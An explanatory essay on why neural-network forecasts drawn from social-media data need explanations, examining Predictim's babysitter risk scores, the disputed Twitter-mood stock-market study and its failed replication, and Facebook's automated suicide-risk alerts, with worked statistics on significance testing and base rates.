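# Why forecasts that neural networks make from social-media data should be explainable

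## How a neural network turns posts into a forecast, and what explaining it means

Social-media forecasting uses people's posts to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a protest will take place, where a share price will move, whether a person is at risk of suicide, or how someone will behave in a job. The estimate, called a forecast, is usually a probability. It often comes from a neural network, a program that computes its output from a very large number of numerical settings called weights. An automatic procedure fits these weights to examples, so developers do not set them by hand. Many such networks are black boxes, meaning that the people who rely on them can see the output but cannot follow how the network produced it. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain that process. The need for an explanation is clearest when one person acts on a forecast and another bears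 the consequences, as happened with an American babysitting service in 2018.

### Predictim

Predictim, a start-up from an incubator at the University of California, Berkeley, sold parents automated ratings of babysitters. For $24.99, its software scanned a sitter's Facebook, Twitter and Instagram history and rated the sitter from 1 to 5, with 5 the riskiest, on bullying and harassment, disrespectful attitude, explicit content and drug use. *Wanted* (2018), by Drew Harwell of the Washington Post, describes a mother near Los Angeles who ordered a scan of a 24-year-old sitter she trusted. The software rated the sitter a very low risk for drug abuse but a 2 out of 5 for bullying and disrespect. It gave no reason for the 2, but the mother still began to have doubts and wondered why the score was not a 1.

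Harwell reported that, except in the highest-risk cases, parents got only a suggestion of questionable behaviour, without the phrases or links behind it. Another mother, whose sitter the software had flagged for possible bullying, could not tell whether it had picked up a film quotation, a song lyric or real abuse. The sitters knew even less, because the company sent the report to the parent, who did not have to share it. The 24-year-old had agreed to the scan thinking that parents would look through her posts, and nobody had told her the result. She could have refused, but the company told parents when a sitter refused and warned sitters that the parent could not hire them until they complied.

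For *Predictim Claims Its AI Can Flag 'Risky' Babysitters* (2018), a Gizmodo reporter tried the service on seven people, including the company's chief executive, Sal Parsa. The reporter's own babysitter scored 3 for disrespect, while a comedian friend whose feed is full of obscene jokes about named politicians scored 2. A 3 in any category sent the case to a human reviewer, who let the babysitter's rating stand. It also opened the flagged posts to the customer, so the reporter could see what had counted against the sitter: jokes about herself, a complaint about the legal system, and a retweet about a television drama.

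The babysitter is Black and the comedian is white. Joel Simonoff, the chief technology officer, answered that race was not an input to the system. Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Gizmodo that a model can still learn to associate ways of speaking common among Black people with disrespect. Another Black friend of the reporter got the lowest risk level, and seven scans are too few to show whether race affected the scores. An explanation of what in the posts had raised the score would have helped much more than further scans.

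Predictim's executives denied selling a black box. Parsa told the BBC, in *Predictim babysitter app*, that there was proof behind every flag, and he told CBS News, in *AI babysitting service Predictim vows to stay online*, that additional models stacked on the system made its output explainable. The demonstration dashboard the company showed the BBC described one person as having a "high likelihood of being a bad hire". The page ended with a disclaimer that accuracy was not guaranteed.

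The platforms acted to enforce their own rules on data use, not because the ratings might be inaccurate or came without reasons. Facebook had already restricted Predictim's access to user data under a rule that bars developers from using personal data to evaluate people for hiring or eligibility, according to a Washington Post report carried by NDTV, and it opened an investigation into whether the company was scraping (automatically copying) profiles. Twitter withdrew Predictim's access to its programming interfaces because it prohibits surveillance, including background checks. Parsa said the company would continue using publicly available data. In December 2018, in response to public criticism, the company stopped new scans and offered refunds, as Harwell reported in *AI start-up that screens babysitters halts launch, citing heavy backlash*.

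### From a post to a score

Simonoff gave Gizmodo a rough description of how the software worked. It turned the words of a post into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A convolutional neural network then classified the post as, for example, aggressive, abusive or polite, and further models turned these results into risk levels. The example below uses the harmless post "I could murder a pizza". Its numbers are invented because the company would not disclose where its training data came from, but its steps are standard for this type of network.

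First the software splits the post into words and looks up a vector of perhaps 300 numbers for each word. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors for "murder" and "kill" end up close together. None of the 300 numbers has a name or a meaning of its own.

The next layer consists of filters. Each filter is a set of weights applied to a window of, say, three words that slides along the post. At each position, the filter multiplies the 900 numbers in the window by 900 weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. In symbols, h = max(0, w·x + b), where x stands for the numbers in the window, w for the weights and b for the constant. The network may have a hundred such filters, and it keeps the highest value each one produces in the post. Further layers take these values as inputs and repeat the operation,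 so later values depend on combinations of combinations of words.

The last layer forms one more weighted sum, z, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is 1.2, p is about 0.77. If people labelled the training posts, this is an estimated 77 per cent chance that they would have called this post aggressive, not that the writer is aggressive. Inferring how the writer treats a child would be a still larger step.

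A threshold then turns the score into an action. If the operator flags every post that scores above 0.5, the pizza post counts against the sitter, but with a threshold of 0.8 it does not. Another rule or model combines the results for all the posts into a rating from 1 to 5. At Predictim, a rating of 3 sent the sitter's case to the human reviewer. People chose that cut-off, so an explanation of why a case went to the reviewer is incomplete if it covers the network but not the threshold.

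A training program sets the weights. It repeatedly runs labelled posts through the network, compares each output with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers decide how this procedure runs, but not what any particular weight will be for, and they cannot look that up afterwards.

### Why the weights do not explain the score

A vocabulary of 20,000 words with 300 numbers each gives the network six million weights before the first filter, and large language models have billions. Size is the smaller part of the difficulty, though. With enough patience, someone could check every multiplication for the pizza post and see exactly how the network reached 0.77, but still not know whether "murder" was responsible, why "pizza" failed to cancel it, or whether "I could kill for a coffee" would get a similar score. This is because the effect of each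 weight depends on the other weights. It changes the forecast only if the rest of the sum is large enough to keep the total above zero and the later layers pass the result on.

It is also not possible to simply label each of the network's internal units. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that single units, or neurons, often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. A unit that responds to threats might also respond to football results. They also note that two models with identical outputs can compute them very differently, one using features that hold up in new situations and the other using accidental correlations. A company that buys a model cannot tell from good results on test posts which of these kinds it has.

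By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into more readable pieces. But many of these features may play no causal part in the output, and an analysis can find one pathway behind a behaviour while missing others that contribute to it. The work also takes a lot of computing and researchers' time. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. For a firm selling scans at $25, this kind of analysis is not a practical way to answer a sitter who wants to know why she scored a 2.

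### Where the opacity comes from

The difficulty of following a learned model is only one reason why people cannot see how a forecast was made. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article on spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, separates it from two others. A company or state may deliberately keep the workings secret, and most people lack the technical training to read the code even if they have it. The first difficulty comes from how learned models work and the scale at which they operate, so even trained people with full access face it.

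Predictim's customers faced all of these at once. The company kept its data sources private, few parents could have evaluated a convolutional network, and even an expert would have found the network hard to understand.

Explanation methods deal directly only with the opacity of the learned model. They can also help people who lack technical training, but only if someone puts the results into ordinary language. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant without technical knowledge who receives the output of SHAP, a widely used attribution method (one that assigns each part of the input a number for its contribution). Explanation methods cannot remove secrecy, which takes a law, a contract or a willing company. Applying a method requires at least being able to run the model on inputs of one's choosing, and the owner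 decides who may do that and who sees the result. Owners have a motive to refuse, because a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have led to a different output, can reveal the income at which a bank starts to approve loans.

The phrase "black box" obscures this difference, so the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) give its two meanings separate names in a technical specification on explainability. A "closed box" is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An "opaque box" is a system that is not interpretable on its own. If Predictim had published all its weights, its system would no longer have been a closed box, but it would still have been an opaque one.

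### Who needs an explanation, and for what

How good an explanation is depends on its purpose. Developers need explanations to find faults. Predictim's system rated mild jokes as worse than obscene ones, and an explanation of what drove the two scores might have helped its engineers find a flaw in the training labels or in how the system treated retweets.

The decision-maker, here the parent, has to judge how much to rely on the forecast. It would help the parent to know that a score of 2 for bullying is based on a song lyric, rather than how convolution works, because the parent could then disregard the score.

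The affected person, who is the subject of the forecast or bears its consequences, needs grounds on which to contest it. The sitter in Harwell's report said that she would have wanted to investigate. Martens and colleagues distinguish between explaining why a system refused someone credit and explaining why that person is not creditworthy. Similarly, an explanation of the model can show the sitter which posts produced the 2, but it cannot establish that she is disrespectful. Once she knew which posts they were, she could argue that the software had misread a joke, or that her jokes have no bearing on child care. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives some job applicants a similar opportunity by requiring employers to notify them of a background check and let them dispute it. While the Gizmodo reporter was testing the service, a notice appeared on Predictim's site stating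 that the company was not a consumer reporting agency under that act and that customers must not use its reports for employment decisions.

Overseers, such as regulators, auditors and courts, have to assign responsibility when a rating is wrong. The fault could lie with whoever labelled the training posts, whoever set the threshold, the reviewer who let the rating stand, or the parent who ignored the disclaimer. To find out who was at fault, an overseer needs a record of the whole process, and a list of influential words is only a small part of that record.

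These needs can conflict, because the formal documentation that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a sitter, and the detail that helps an engineer can overwhelm a parent. In practice, engineers' needs have tended to come first. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with people at organisations that used explanation methods, found that explanations of single predictions were used mainly by engineers and data scientists, mostly to check models before release, and seldom reached end users. *Information That Matters* (2024) instead studied people without AI expertise whom algorithmic decisions could affect. Participants asked their own questions about such systems, and the researchers answered them aloud. The paper catalogues these questions and highlights one subject that technical methods do not address, the intention behind a system. For example, showing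 a sitter how much each word contributed to a rating does not explain what the company wants the rating for.

### Interpretable models, post hoc explanations and faithfulness

The first of two broad ways to explain a forecast is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few quantities. Coussement, Abedin and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for enhanced decision-making*, call these "glass-box" models and name regression and decision trees as the usual examples. The inputs also have to be understandable. The paper mentions work on finding influential customers on X, formerly Twitter, in which researchers turned posts into variables such as the readability and structure of a message and the user's network and behaviour. A manager can make sense of a weighted sum of such variables,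 but not of a weighted sum of 300 unnamed numbers, however simple the formula is.

The alternative is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the opaque model's prediction afterwards and leaves the model unchanged. Parsa's models stacked on top of the classifier appear to be an example. Martens and colleagues find it ironic to remedy one complicated layer of technology by adding another. A more serious problem is that the explaining method and the model are different systems, so they can disagree.

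An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Martens and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. A bank's system turns down a loan, and the explanation names the applicant's unstable employment, although the model doesn't use employment stability. The loan officer and the applicant both find the reason sensible, so the applicant might keep the same job for two years, apply again and get the same refusal. Without an explanation, the applicant would at least have known that the reason was missing. Jacovi and Goldberg, discussing a judge who consults a forecast of reoffending, suggest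 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

The posts that Predictim showed its customers raise the same doubt. A parent could judge whether a flagged joke seemed offensive, which is a judgement of plausibility, but the dashboard did not show whether the joke had moved the rating from 2 to 3. People cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading explanations more carefully either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, without relying on human approval. Jacovi and Goldberg hold interpretable models to the same standard, treating interpretability by design as a claim that has to be checked.

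An explanation short enough to be useful probably can't be completely faithful, because it simplifies and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task, or for a given set of inputs, or even a single input. The answer depends on who needs the explanation. An engineer looking for recurring faults can work with explanations that are right about most posts, but a sitter who contests a rating needs the one about her own posts to be right.

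## Forecasting the stock market from the mood of Twitter

Predictim's customers could not easily check whether a rating was right, but anyone can look up share prices, so stock-market forecasts can be tested much more strictly. *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010) reported that the mood of Twitter users helped to predict, with 87.6 per cent accuracy, whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, would rise or fall. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Computational Science* in 2011, drew thousands of citations, and led a London firm to start a hedge fund.

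### From tweets to a mood

The researchers had 9,853,498 tweets that about 2.7 million users posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They used only tweets with phrases such as "I feel", "I'm" or "makes me", which suggest that the writer is describing a mood, and dropped any that contained links.

The researchers scored each day's tweets with two tools. They used lists of positive and negative words from OpinionFinder, an existing program, to calculate a daily ratio. They built the other tool, GPOMS, to measure six dimensions of mood, which they named Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. They started with the 72 terms of a psychological questionnaire and expanded them to 964 by adding words that often occur with them in a large Google collection of phrases from the web. Each term is weighted by how strongly it is associated with the original ones, and the day's score for Calm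 is a weighted sum of the matching terms.

### Whether mood comes before prices

To find out whether mood carries advance information about prices, Bollen and colleagues used a Granger causality test. Despite its name, it tests prediction, not causation. One equation estimates today's change in the Dow from its changes over the previous n days:

D_t = α + β₁D_(t−1) + … + β_nD_(t−n) + error

A second equation adds the mood scores of the same n days, with the terms γ₁X_(t−1) + … + γ_nX_(t−n). If it fits significantly better than the first, past mood contains information that past prices lack. Comparing the equations gives a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least this large if mood had no predictive value.

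Testing seven mood series at lags of one to seven days gave 49 p-values. Four of them, all for Calm at lags of two to five days, were below the usual limit of 0.05. Luck alone would put two or three below it. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the limit by 49, lowering it to about 0.001, but the lowest value in the paper is 0.013. A commenter defending the paper on mathbabe's blog post about the dispute, *Academic publishing versus retraction* (2015), replied that random noise would not produce such consistent values within a column. That is a fair point, but neighbouring values tend to agree anyway because the tests in a column overlap. The equation with five days of mood, for example, includes the four days in the one before.

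Another problem is that each day's mood score depended partly on later tweets, because Bollen and colleagues put the scores on a common scale by comparing each day with the average of the days before and after it. In *Shy of the Character Limit*, Lachanski and Pav (2017) simulated a market in which mood reacts to the same day's prices and predicts nothing. Yet after this kind of scaling, mood was correlated with later price changes. It is unclear whether Bollen and colleagues used the scaled scores in their Granger test, but they stated in the published version that they did not use them for the neural network.

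### Thirteen days out of fifteen

The figure of 87.6 per cent comes from a self-organising fuzzy neural network. This kind of network adds units as it trains and works with graded categories, so a value can be partly "high". Its inputs were the Dow's values on the previous three days and, in most versions, mood scores for the same days. The researchers trained it on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. They tried eight combinations of inputs. The table converts their percentages into days.

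| Mood scores added to past prices | Days right out of 15 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 13 | 86.7% |
| Calm and Happy | 12 | 80.0% |
| None | 11 | 73.3% |
| OpinionFinder | 11 | 73.3% |
| Calm and Kind | 11 | 73.3% |
| Calm and Alert | 9 | 60.0% |
| Calm and Vital | 9 | 60.0% |
| Calm and Sure | 7 | 46.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 87.6 per cent, but its results table gives 86.7. The abstract probably has two digits swapped, since no whole number of days out of 15 comes to 87.6 per cent.

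Fifteen guesses made by coin flip can turn out in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, equally likely ways. Of these, 105 contain exactly 13 correct guesses, 15 contain 14, and one contains 15. The chance of 13 or more is therefore 121/32,768, or about 0.4 per cent. Bollen and colleagues gave 0.32 per cent, which is the chance of exactly 13. To account for the possibility that they had hit on a lucky period, they also considered that their data contained about 10.9 periods of this length, which raised the probability to 3.4 per cent.

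They made no such allowance for the eight combinations. If these were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 13 by luck would be 1 − (1 − 0.0037)⁸, or about 2.9 per cent. The combinations share most of their inputs, so the true figure is probably lower. If someone could choose the best period as well as the best combination, the chance would be up to about 28 per cent on the same assumption. That is a worst case, because the researchers gave a reason for choosing December, which was that prices had stabilised after a volatile autumn. But a test over three quiet weeks is weak evidence of how the method would do in other markets.

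A coin flip is also too weak a baseline. The network got 11 of the 15 days right without any tweets, and adding the score for Calm raised that to 13. A forecaster who is right 11 times out of 15 in the long run would get 13 or more right in about one in five such tests. The rest of the table shows how unstable such a short test is. When the score for Sure was added to the best combination, the number of correct days fell from 13 to 7. Bollen and colleagues took this to mean that Sure contained no useful information, but the same drop could also occur if the 13 was lucky and the 7 was an ordinary result.

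### What outsiders could not inspect

The paper stated that all data sets and methods were available on a project website, but Lachanski and Pav describe the mood algorithm as proprietary. They say they had repeatedly asked the researchers for help since 2012 without a meaningful response. They could not find the "scoring table" that turned matching words into moods, or learn how many days the scaling window covered. They also could not tell why the Granger test used only 342,255 tweets, when they had found mood content in 787,715 tweets from the same months using their own word lists.

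The neural network caused very little of this opacity. A weighted count of 964 terms is interpretable if the terms and weights are published. Readers could then have checked, for example, whether the tool counted a tweet as calm when an anxious writer had described someone else as "composed".

Even the full word list would not have explained why calm should move share prices. Bollen and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show the mechanism, and speculated that the public might be invested heavily enough in the market for its mood to affect prices. The timing makes this harder to believe. Lachanski and Pav point out that in earlier research, shifts in collective mood affected the market immediately and the effect usually faded within a day, whereas the supposed effect of Calm appeared only after two days and lasted several more.

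Criticism was also hard to publish. According to mathbabe, whose author doubted the paper's result but had not read the paper, a critic sent the journal a letter arguing that the findings were consistent with selective use of data. Two reviewers saw merit in the letter. The editor asked for changes, then rejected it after a further, scathing review that had the name of one of the paper's authors on it. Commenters disagreed about whether this was improper, since authors normally have a right to reply.

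### The attempt to reproduce it

Lachanski and Pav bought tweets from Twitter using the original search phrases. They estimated that their data included about 90 per cent of the original sample; the rest had since been deleted. They did not have the original algorithm, so they built two calmness measures of their own and relied mainly on the one that looked more like the published graph.

In the original window, from February to November 2008, this measure showed some relation to later changes in the Dow, with a lowest p-value of 0.029. They then moved the start back to July 2007, which added earlier tweets that Bollen and colleagues had left out without explanation, and the effect was no longer significant at any lag.

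Lachanski and Pav also tested forecasts on 40 later trading days, using a linear and a non-linear model, each trained once on the short window and once on the long one. Adding mood raised the share of correct directions in two of the four cases (from 60 to 62.5 per cent and from 50 to 55), made no difference in one, and lowered it from 67.5 to 57.5 in the other. None of the differences was statistically significant. They concluded that the original result probably came from data snooping, which means trying many analyses on the same data until one fits the noise. They cannot prove this, because the original measure might have picked up something that theirs missed.

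### The fund

Derwent Capital Markets had meanwhile hired Bollen and Mao as consultants. According to the Indiana Daily Student's *British hedge fund invests 25 million pounds for IU professor’s Twitter research* (2011), investors had pledged £25 million, and the founder, Paul Hawtin, expected returns of 15 to 20 per cent even in a year when markets fell. Bollen told the newspaper that he had turned to the stock market to validate his mood measure, and that it was "one of the best correlations we found". If he looked at several correlations before choosing this one, the published probabilities do not account for that selection either.

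The fund opened on 1 July 2011. That month Hawtin reported an accuracy of 80 to 90 per cent in a six-month trial, but admitted that "we still do not fully understand the correlation" (Bischoff, *Derwent Capital's 'Twitter fund' sees negative sentiment and expects downturn*, 2011). The firm liquidated the fund after a month in which it returned 1.86 per cent, more than the market (The Next Web, *That Twitter-based hedge fund?*, 2012). Hawtin blamed the closure on the fall in share prices in August 2011, which had scared off investors (Institutional Investor, *Derwent Capital Markets Closes Twitter Fund*). He moved the technology to a trading platform for the public, and put the successor company up for auction in February 2013. The guide price was almost £5 million, but bidding ended at £120,000, and the bids were not binding (IR Impact, *DCM Capital auctions itself online*, 2013).

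One month of trading is too little to confirm or refute the forecasts, but Pav's simulation is stronger evidence. If the network's accuracy had held at all times, trading on its forecasts would have earned a Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of that excess return) of more than eight, far above the range of published market-timing strategies. A fund with forecasts that good should have attracted enough investors to stay open, but this one closed for lack of them.

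### Removing articles until the forecast flips

More recent language models are much better at reading financial text, but this has not made short-term prices easy to forecast. Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) used news articles instead of posts in *Can News Predict the Market?* Their system scores each article about a company as bullish, bearish or neutral, and weights it by factors such as its age and the kind of event it reports. It then combines the scores to forecast whether the share price will rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next 1 to 31 days.

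They tested five language models on 192 cases from eight companies that they had kept out of the tuning data. The models were right in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, whereas always answering "level" would have been right in 48.4 per cent. One model, FinGPT, classified the sentiment of clear-cut financial sentences correctly almost 99 per cent of the time but got only 38 per cent of the price forecasts right, so accuracy in classifying sentiment evidently does not ensure accuracy in forecasting prices.

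The system also explains its forecasts. It uses LIME, an attribution method, to show which words in an article mattered. It also looks for a counterfactual explanation called a flip set by removing the articles that support the forecast, starting with the most influential, until the forecast changes. The median number of removals was ten, but 20 of the 192 forecasts changed after one. The system recalculates the forecast from the remaining articles, so the result describes what the model actually does, though removing articles in a different order might produce a smaller set.

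Six flags then warn of weak evidence.

| Flag | Condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Fewer than 5 articles | 0% |
| Weight concentration | A few articles carry most of the weight | 0% |
| Label margin | Top two scores less than 0.15 apart | 11.5% |
| Source diversity | More than 60% of articles from one source | 97.4% |
| Flip sensitivity | Forecast flips after 5 or fewer removals | 35.4% |
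| Horizon coverage | Gap in the period the articles should cover | 20.8% |

A forecast's reliability is rated HIGH if it has at most one flag, MEDIUM if it has two and LOW if it has three or more. Accuracy was 49.4 per cent for HIGH, 28.9 for MEDIUM and 26.3 for LOW. These percentages fit 41 correct forecasts out of 83, 26 out of 90 and 5 out of 19, so the LOW group is very small. The source flag applied to almost every forecast and two others to none, so the rating depends almost entirely on the remaining three. The rating separates better forecasts from worse ones, but even the HIGH group barely beat the 48.4 per cent that always giving the same answer would achieve over all the cases.

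### What such explanations would have missed in 2010

A flip set could have exposed faults in the Twitter study's mood measure. If a day's forecast had depended on a few dozen tweets containing one ambiguous word, an investor would have had good reason to distrust it. The flags for thin or concentrated evidence would probably not have triggered, though, because the Granger sample alone averaged about 1,400 tweets a day.

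The main weakness would have gone unnoticed because it did not lie in any single forecast. An explanation that the network predicted a rise on a certain day because Calm had gone up three days earlier could be faithful to the network even if the network had learned a coincidence. None of the six flags shows how many days were in the test, how many combinations did worse, or how many earlier versions of the word list there were. Lachanski and Pav cite a presentation in which Bollen and Mao said that GPOMS had gone through many versions. An audit trail, a stored record of the data and processing steps behind a forecast, could have revealed those choices if it had included the discarded attempts.

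Only new data could show whether the relation between calm and prices was real. Karaoglu and Gowda also found that their forecasts were poor by comparing them with actual prices, not by reading the explanations. Openness still matters for such a test, because if Bollen and colleagues had released their word weights and scoring rules, Lachanski and Pav could have tested the original measure on the 2007 tweets, and a failure would have counted directly against it.

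## Facebook's alerts about users at risk of suicide

A forecast that someone is in danger of suicide is harder to check afterwards than a stock-market forecast, because anyone who takes it seriously tries to prevent the suicide. Facebook began scanning posts for signs of this danger in 2017, after several people had broadcast suicides on its live-video service. If its reviewers think the danger is imminent, they may call the police. Mistakes can leave someone in danger without help or bring police to the home of someone who doesn't need them.

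### From a post to a police visit

For years Facebook relied on friends to report worrying posts, but friends reported many of them late or not at all. Facebook's engineers describe how they added automatic detection (Facebook, 2018). They started with a list of keywords, which worked badly because people also use those words in exaggerated complaints about homework.

They then trained a classifier on chunks of text of varying length. Chunks that are much more common in posts expressing suicidal thoughts than in other posts get positive weights, and chunks that are much less common get negative weights. The weights of the chunks in a post determine its score, so a reviewer could see which chunks raised or lowered it.

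The next version was harder to follow. The engineers added neural networks that, like Predictim's, turn words into vectors. One scores the post, another scores the comments under it, and a third scores each comment separately. The third was trained on comments from posts that had gone to a second review as possible emergencies. In emergencies, friends tended to ask where the writer was, whereas under less urgent posts they offered to talk. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, combines these scores with details such as the hour and the day of the week. In the best version, text accounted for 80 per cent of the inputs' total importance. This overall figure doesn't show why the model raised a particular alert, which might have depended mainly on one comment or on the hour.

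The engineers took the training labels from people's judgements, using posts that friends had reported and reviewers' decisions about them. In *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, Catherine Card (2018) writes that the team's breakthrough was to use reported posts that reviewers had found harmless as negative examples. These posts look much more like real emergencies than ordinary posts do, so they made the training more precise.

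Facebook has described the meaning of the score in two ways. Business Insider's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019) quotes a representative as saying that nearly every post gets a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the highest likelihood of "imminent harm". According to the engineers, the score measures how similar a post is to earlier posts that people had identified as expressing suicidal thoughts. Many more people consider suicide than attempt it. Mason Marks's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019) cites estimates that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million attempted it. Even a perfect detector of suicidal thoughts would be wrong about six times out of seven if people read its score as a forecast of an attempt.

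Posts that score high enough go to a human reviewer, as do posts that friends report. Business Insider reported that the first reviewer does not see the writer's name. If the risk looks imminent, the case moves to a specialised team, with backgrounds ranging from law enforcement to suicide hotlines, that can see more about the person. Staff can show the user helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend, or they can ask the emergency services for a welfare check, a visit to find out whether someone is safe. Facebook said that reviewers called the emergency services in a minority of cases, but it did not disclose exactly how they decided, according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018).

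### The published counts

| Date of statement | Number | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 in one month | Welfare checks after automatic detection |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 since 2017 | Welfare checks after automatic detection |
| November 2018 | 3,500 in a year | Reports to emergency services after automatic detection |
| July 2026 | Over 19,000 in 2025 | Referrals about any post the company became aware of |

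The first figure comes from Guy Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, and the second from Card. The third appeared in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), which specified that the figure excluded checks prompted by users' reports. The second and third figures are hard to reconcile. Together they imply some 2,500 cases in about two months, unless "over 1,000" was a very loose minimum or the company had changed how it counted.

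The latest figure comes from Facebook's parent company, Meta, in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). It includes posts that users reported, so it cannot show how much automatic detection has grown. None of the four figures shows how many of the people were in danger.

The procedure today is broadly similar. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page states that software looks for worrying phrases and comments on Facebook and Instagram "in many countries" and sets the order in which staff review reports. People still decide whether to call the emergency services. The page gives no error rates, and since 2021 the older technical accounts have carried a warning that they may be out of date. Facebook originally left out the European Union because of EU data protection law. Instagram's *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* later announced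 that detection in the United Kingdom would feed into human review, while talks with the EU regulator continued.

In July 2026 Meta extended the approach to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. If a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, Meta alerts the supervising parent after a member of staff reviews the chat. It does this even when the intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. It is also building the ability to call the emergency services about adults' and teenagers' chats.

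### Secret methods and armed visitors

In *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction*, Marks (2018) objected that Facebook kept its methods as trade secrets and published no evidence that they were safe or effective. He wanted the company to disclose at least the factors behind its predictions and what happened after each intervention. Hospitals that develop similar tools from medical records need approval from an ethics board and usually publish their methods, whereas Facebook could choose when to consult an internal board.

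He also argued that the training labels were poor. Facebook did not know which writers had gone on to attempt suicide, so its software might be predicting only what users and reviewers perceive as risk. Card's breakthrough does not solve this problem. If reviewers had wrongly dismissed a certain kind of post, a model trained on their decisions would repeat the mistake.

Marks worries most about harm from the visit itself. Police may enter without a warrant, take someone to hospital by force, or escalate a tense situation. Facebook used the system in some countries where attempted suicide was a crime. Marks describes cases in which American officers shot people during such visits, including a teenager in 2018. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, an overview of such systems, cites a count by Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen of 1,362 people with mental health issues whom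 American police killed between 2015 and August 2020. These cases and the count show that a visit can be dangerous, but not how often the checks Facebook requested end badly.

The New York Times obtained four police reports about Facebook's alerts. In South Carolina, two callers had told the police about a man in danger but not where he was. Facebook supplied his phone's coordinates, and officers found him and took him to hospital. In Massachusetts and Georgia, Facebook called after officers had reached the person. In Ohio, a woman denied having suicidal thoughts, but the officer told her she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody. Four reports are too few to establish a success rate, and it is unclear whether software or a user raised each alert.

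The biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous praised the aim of Facebook's programme in *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation* (2019), but wanted it to meet the standards of clinical research. CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* reported that this would mean review by outside experts and informed consent from users. They also proposed a separate model for each user, which would compare new posts with that person's history. Marks rejected this in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*, arguing that it would require more surveillance and still lack data on real outcomes. A personal history might help to distinguish someone who often makes dark jokes from someone whose writing has suddenly changed, but it would be little use for a person who had given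 no earlier sign.

### Facebook's replies and the case for acting

Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told MPR News that releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system". This is a reason to keep the list of influential phrases private, since people who didn't want help could learn not to use those phrases. It is a weak reason to withhold error rates, because people couldn't learn from them how to evade detection.

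Facebook also denied that the programme was health screening, and said it had chosen to err on the side of offering help quickly. A low threshold makes sense for showing a helpline number, because an unnecessary one only irritates the user for a moment. Sending the police on equally weak evidence is much harder to justify, so Marks recommends giving priority to gentler interventions. Users could not refuse either kind of help, because the company treated using Facebook as consent to the scanning.

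James Toomey defends the alerts more fully in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*. Police already make welfare checks when a parent, flatmate or neighbour is worried, and these people also raise false alarms and miss real danger. Toomey argues that Facebook's software only has to be somewhat better than these haphazard reports, and that making it optional would probably miss many of the people most at risk. He had worked for a university police force and knew of no check there that had escalated dangerously.

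Toomey is right that perfection is the wrong standard. But the software's alerts supplement those of friends and relatives, so it should be judged by how many of its additional alerts are right and how many people they reach in time. Toomey concedes that he has no idea how effective the algorithm is and would like to see data on actual outcomes. His defence and Marks's criticism both depend on that data, which is missing.

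### Ten thousand alarms for ninety people

Those numbers matter because people in immediate danger write only a tiny share of posts. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 posts come from people in danger, and that a model catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Those rates would be good for a hard task.

| | From people in danger | Other posts | Total |
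|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The model's recall, the share of real cases that it catches, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 90/10,089, or about 0.9 per cent. Only one alarm in 112 concerns someone in danger. The general formula is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

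where r is the recall, p the share of posts from people in danger, and f the share of other posts that the model wrongly flags. Because p is so small here, f dominates the result. For half of the alarms to be right at the same recall, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless posts.

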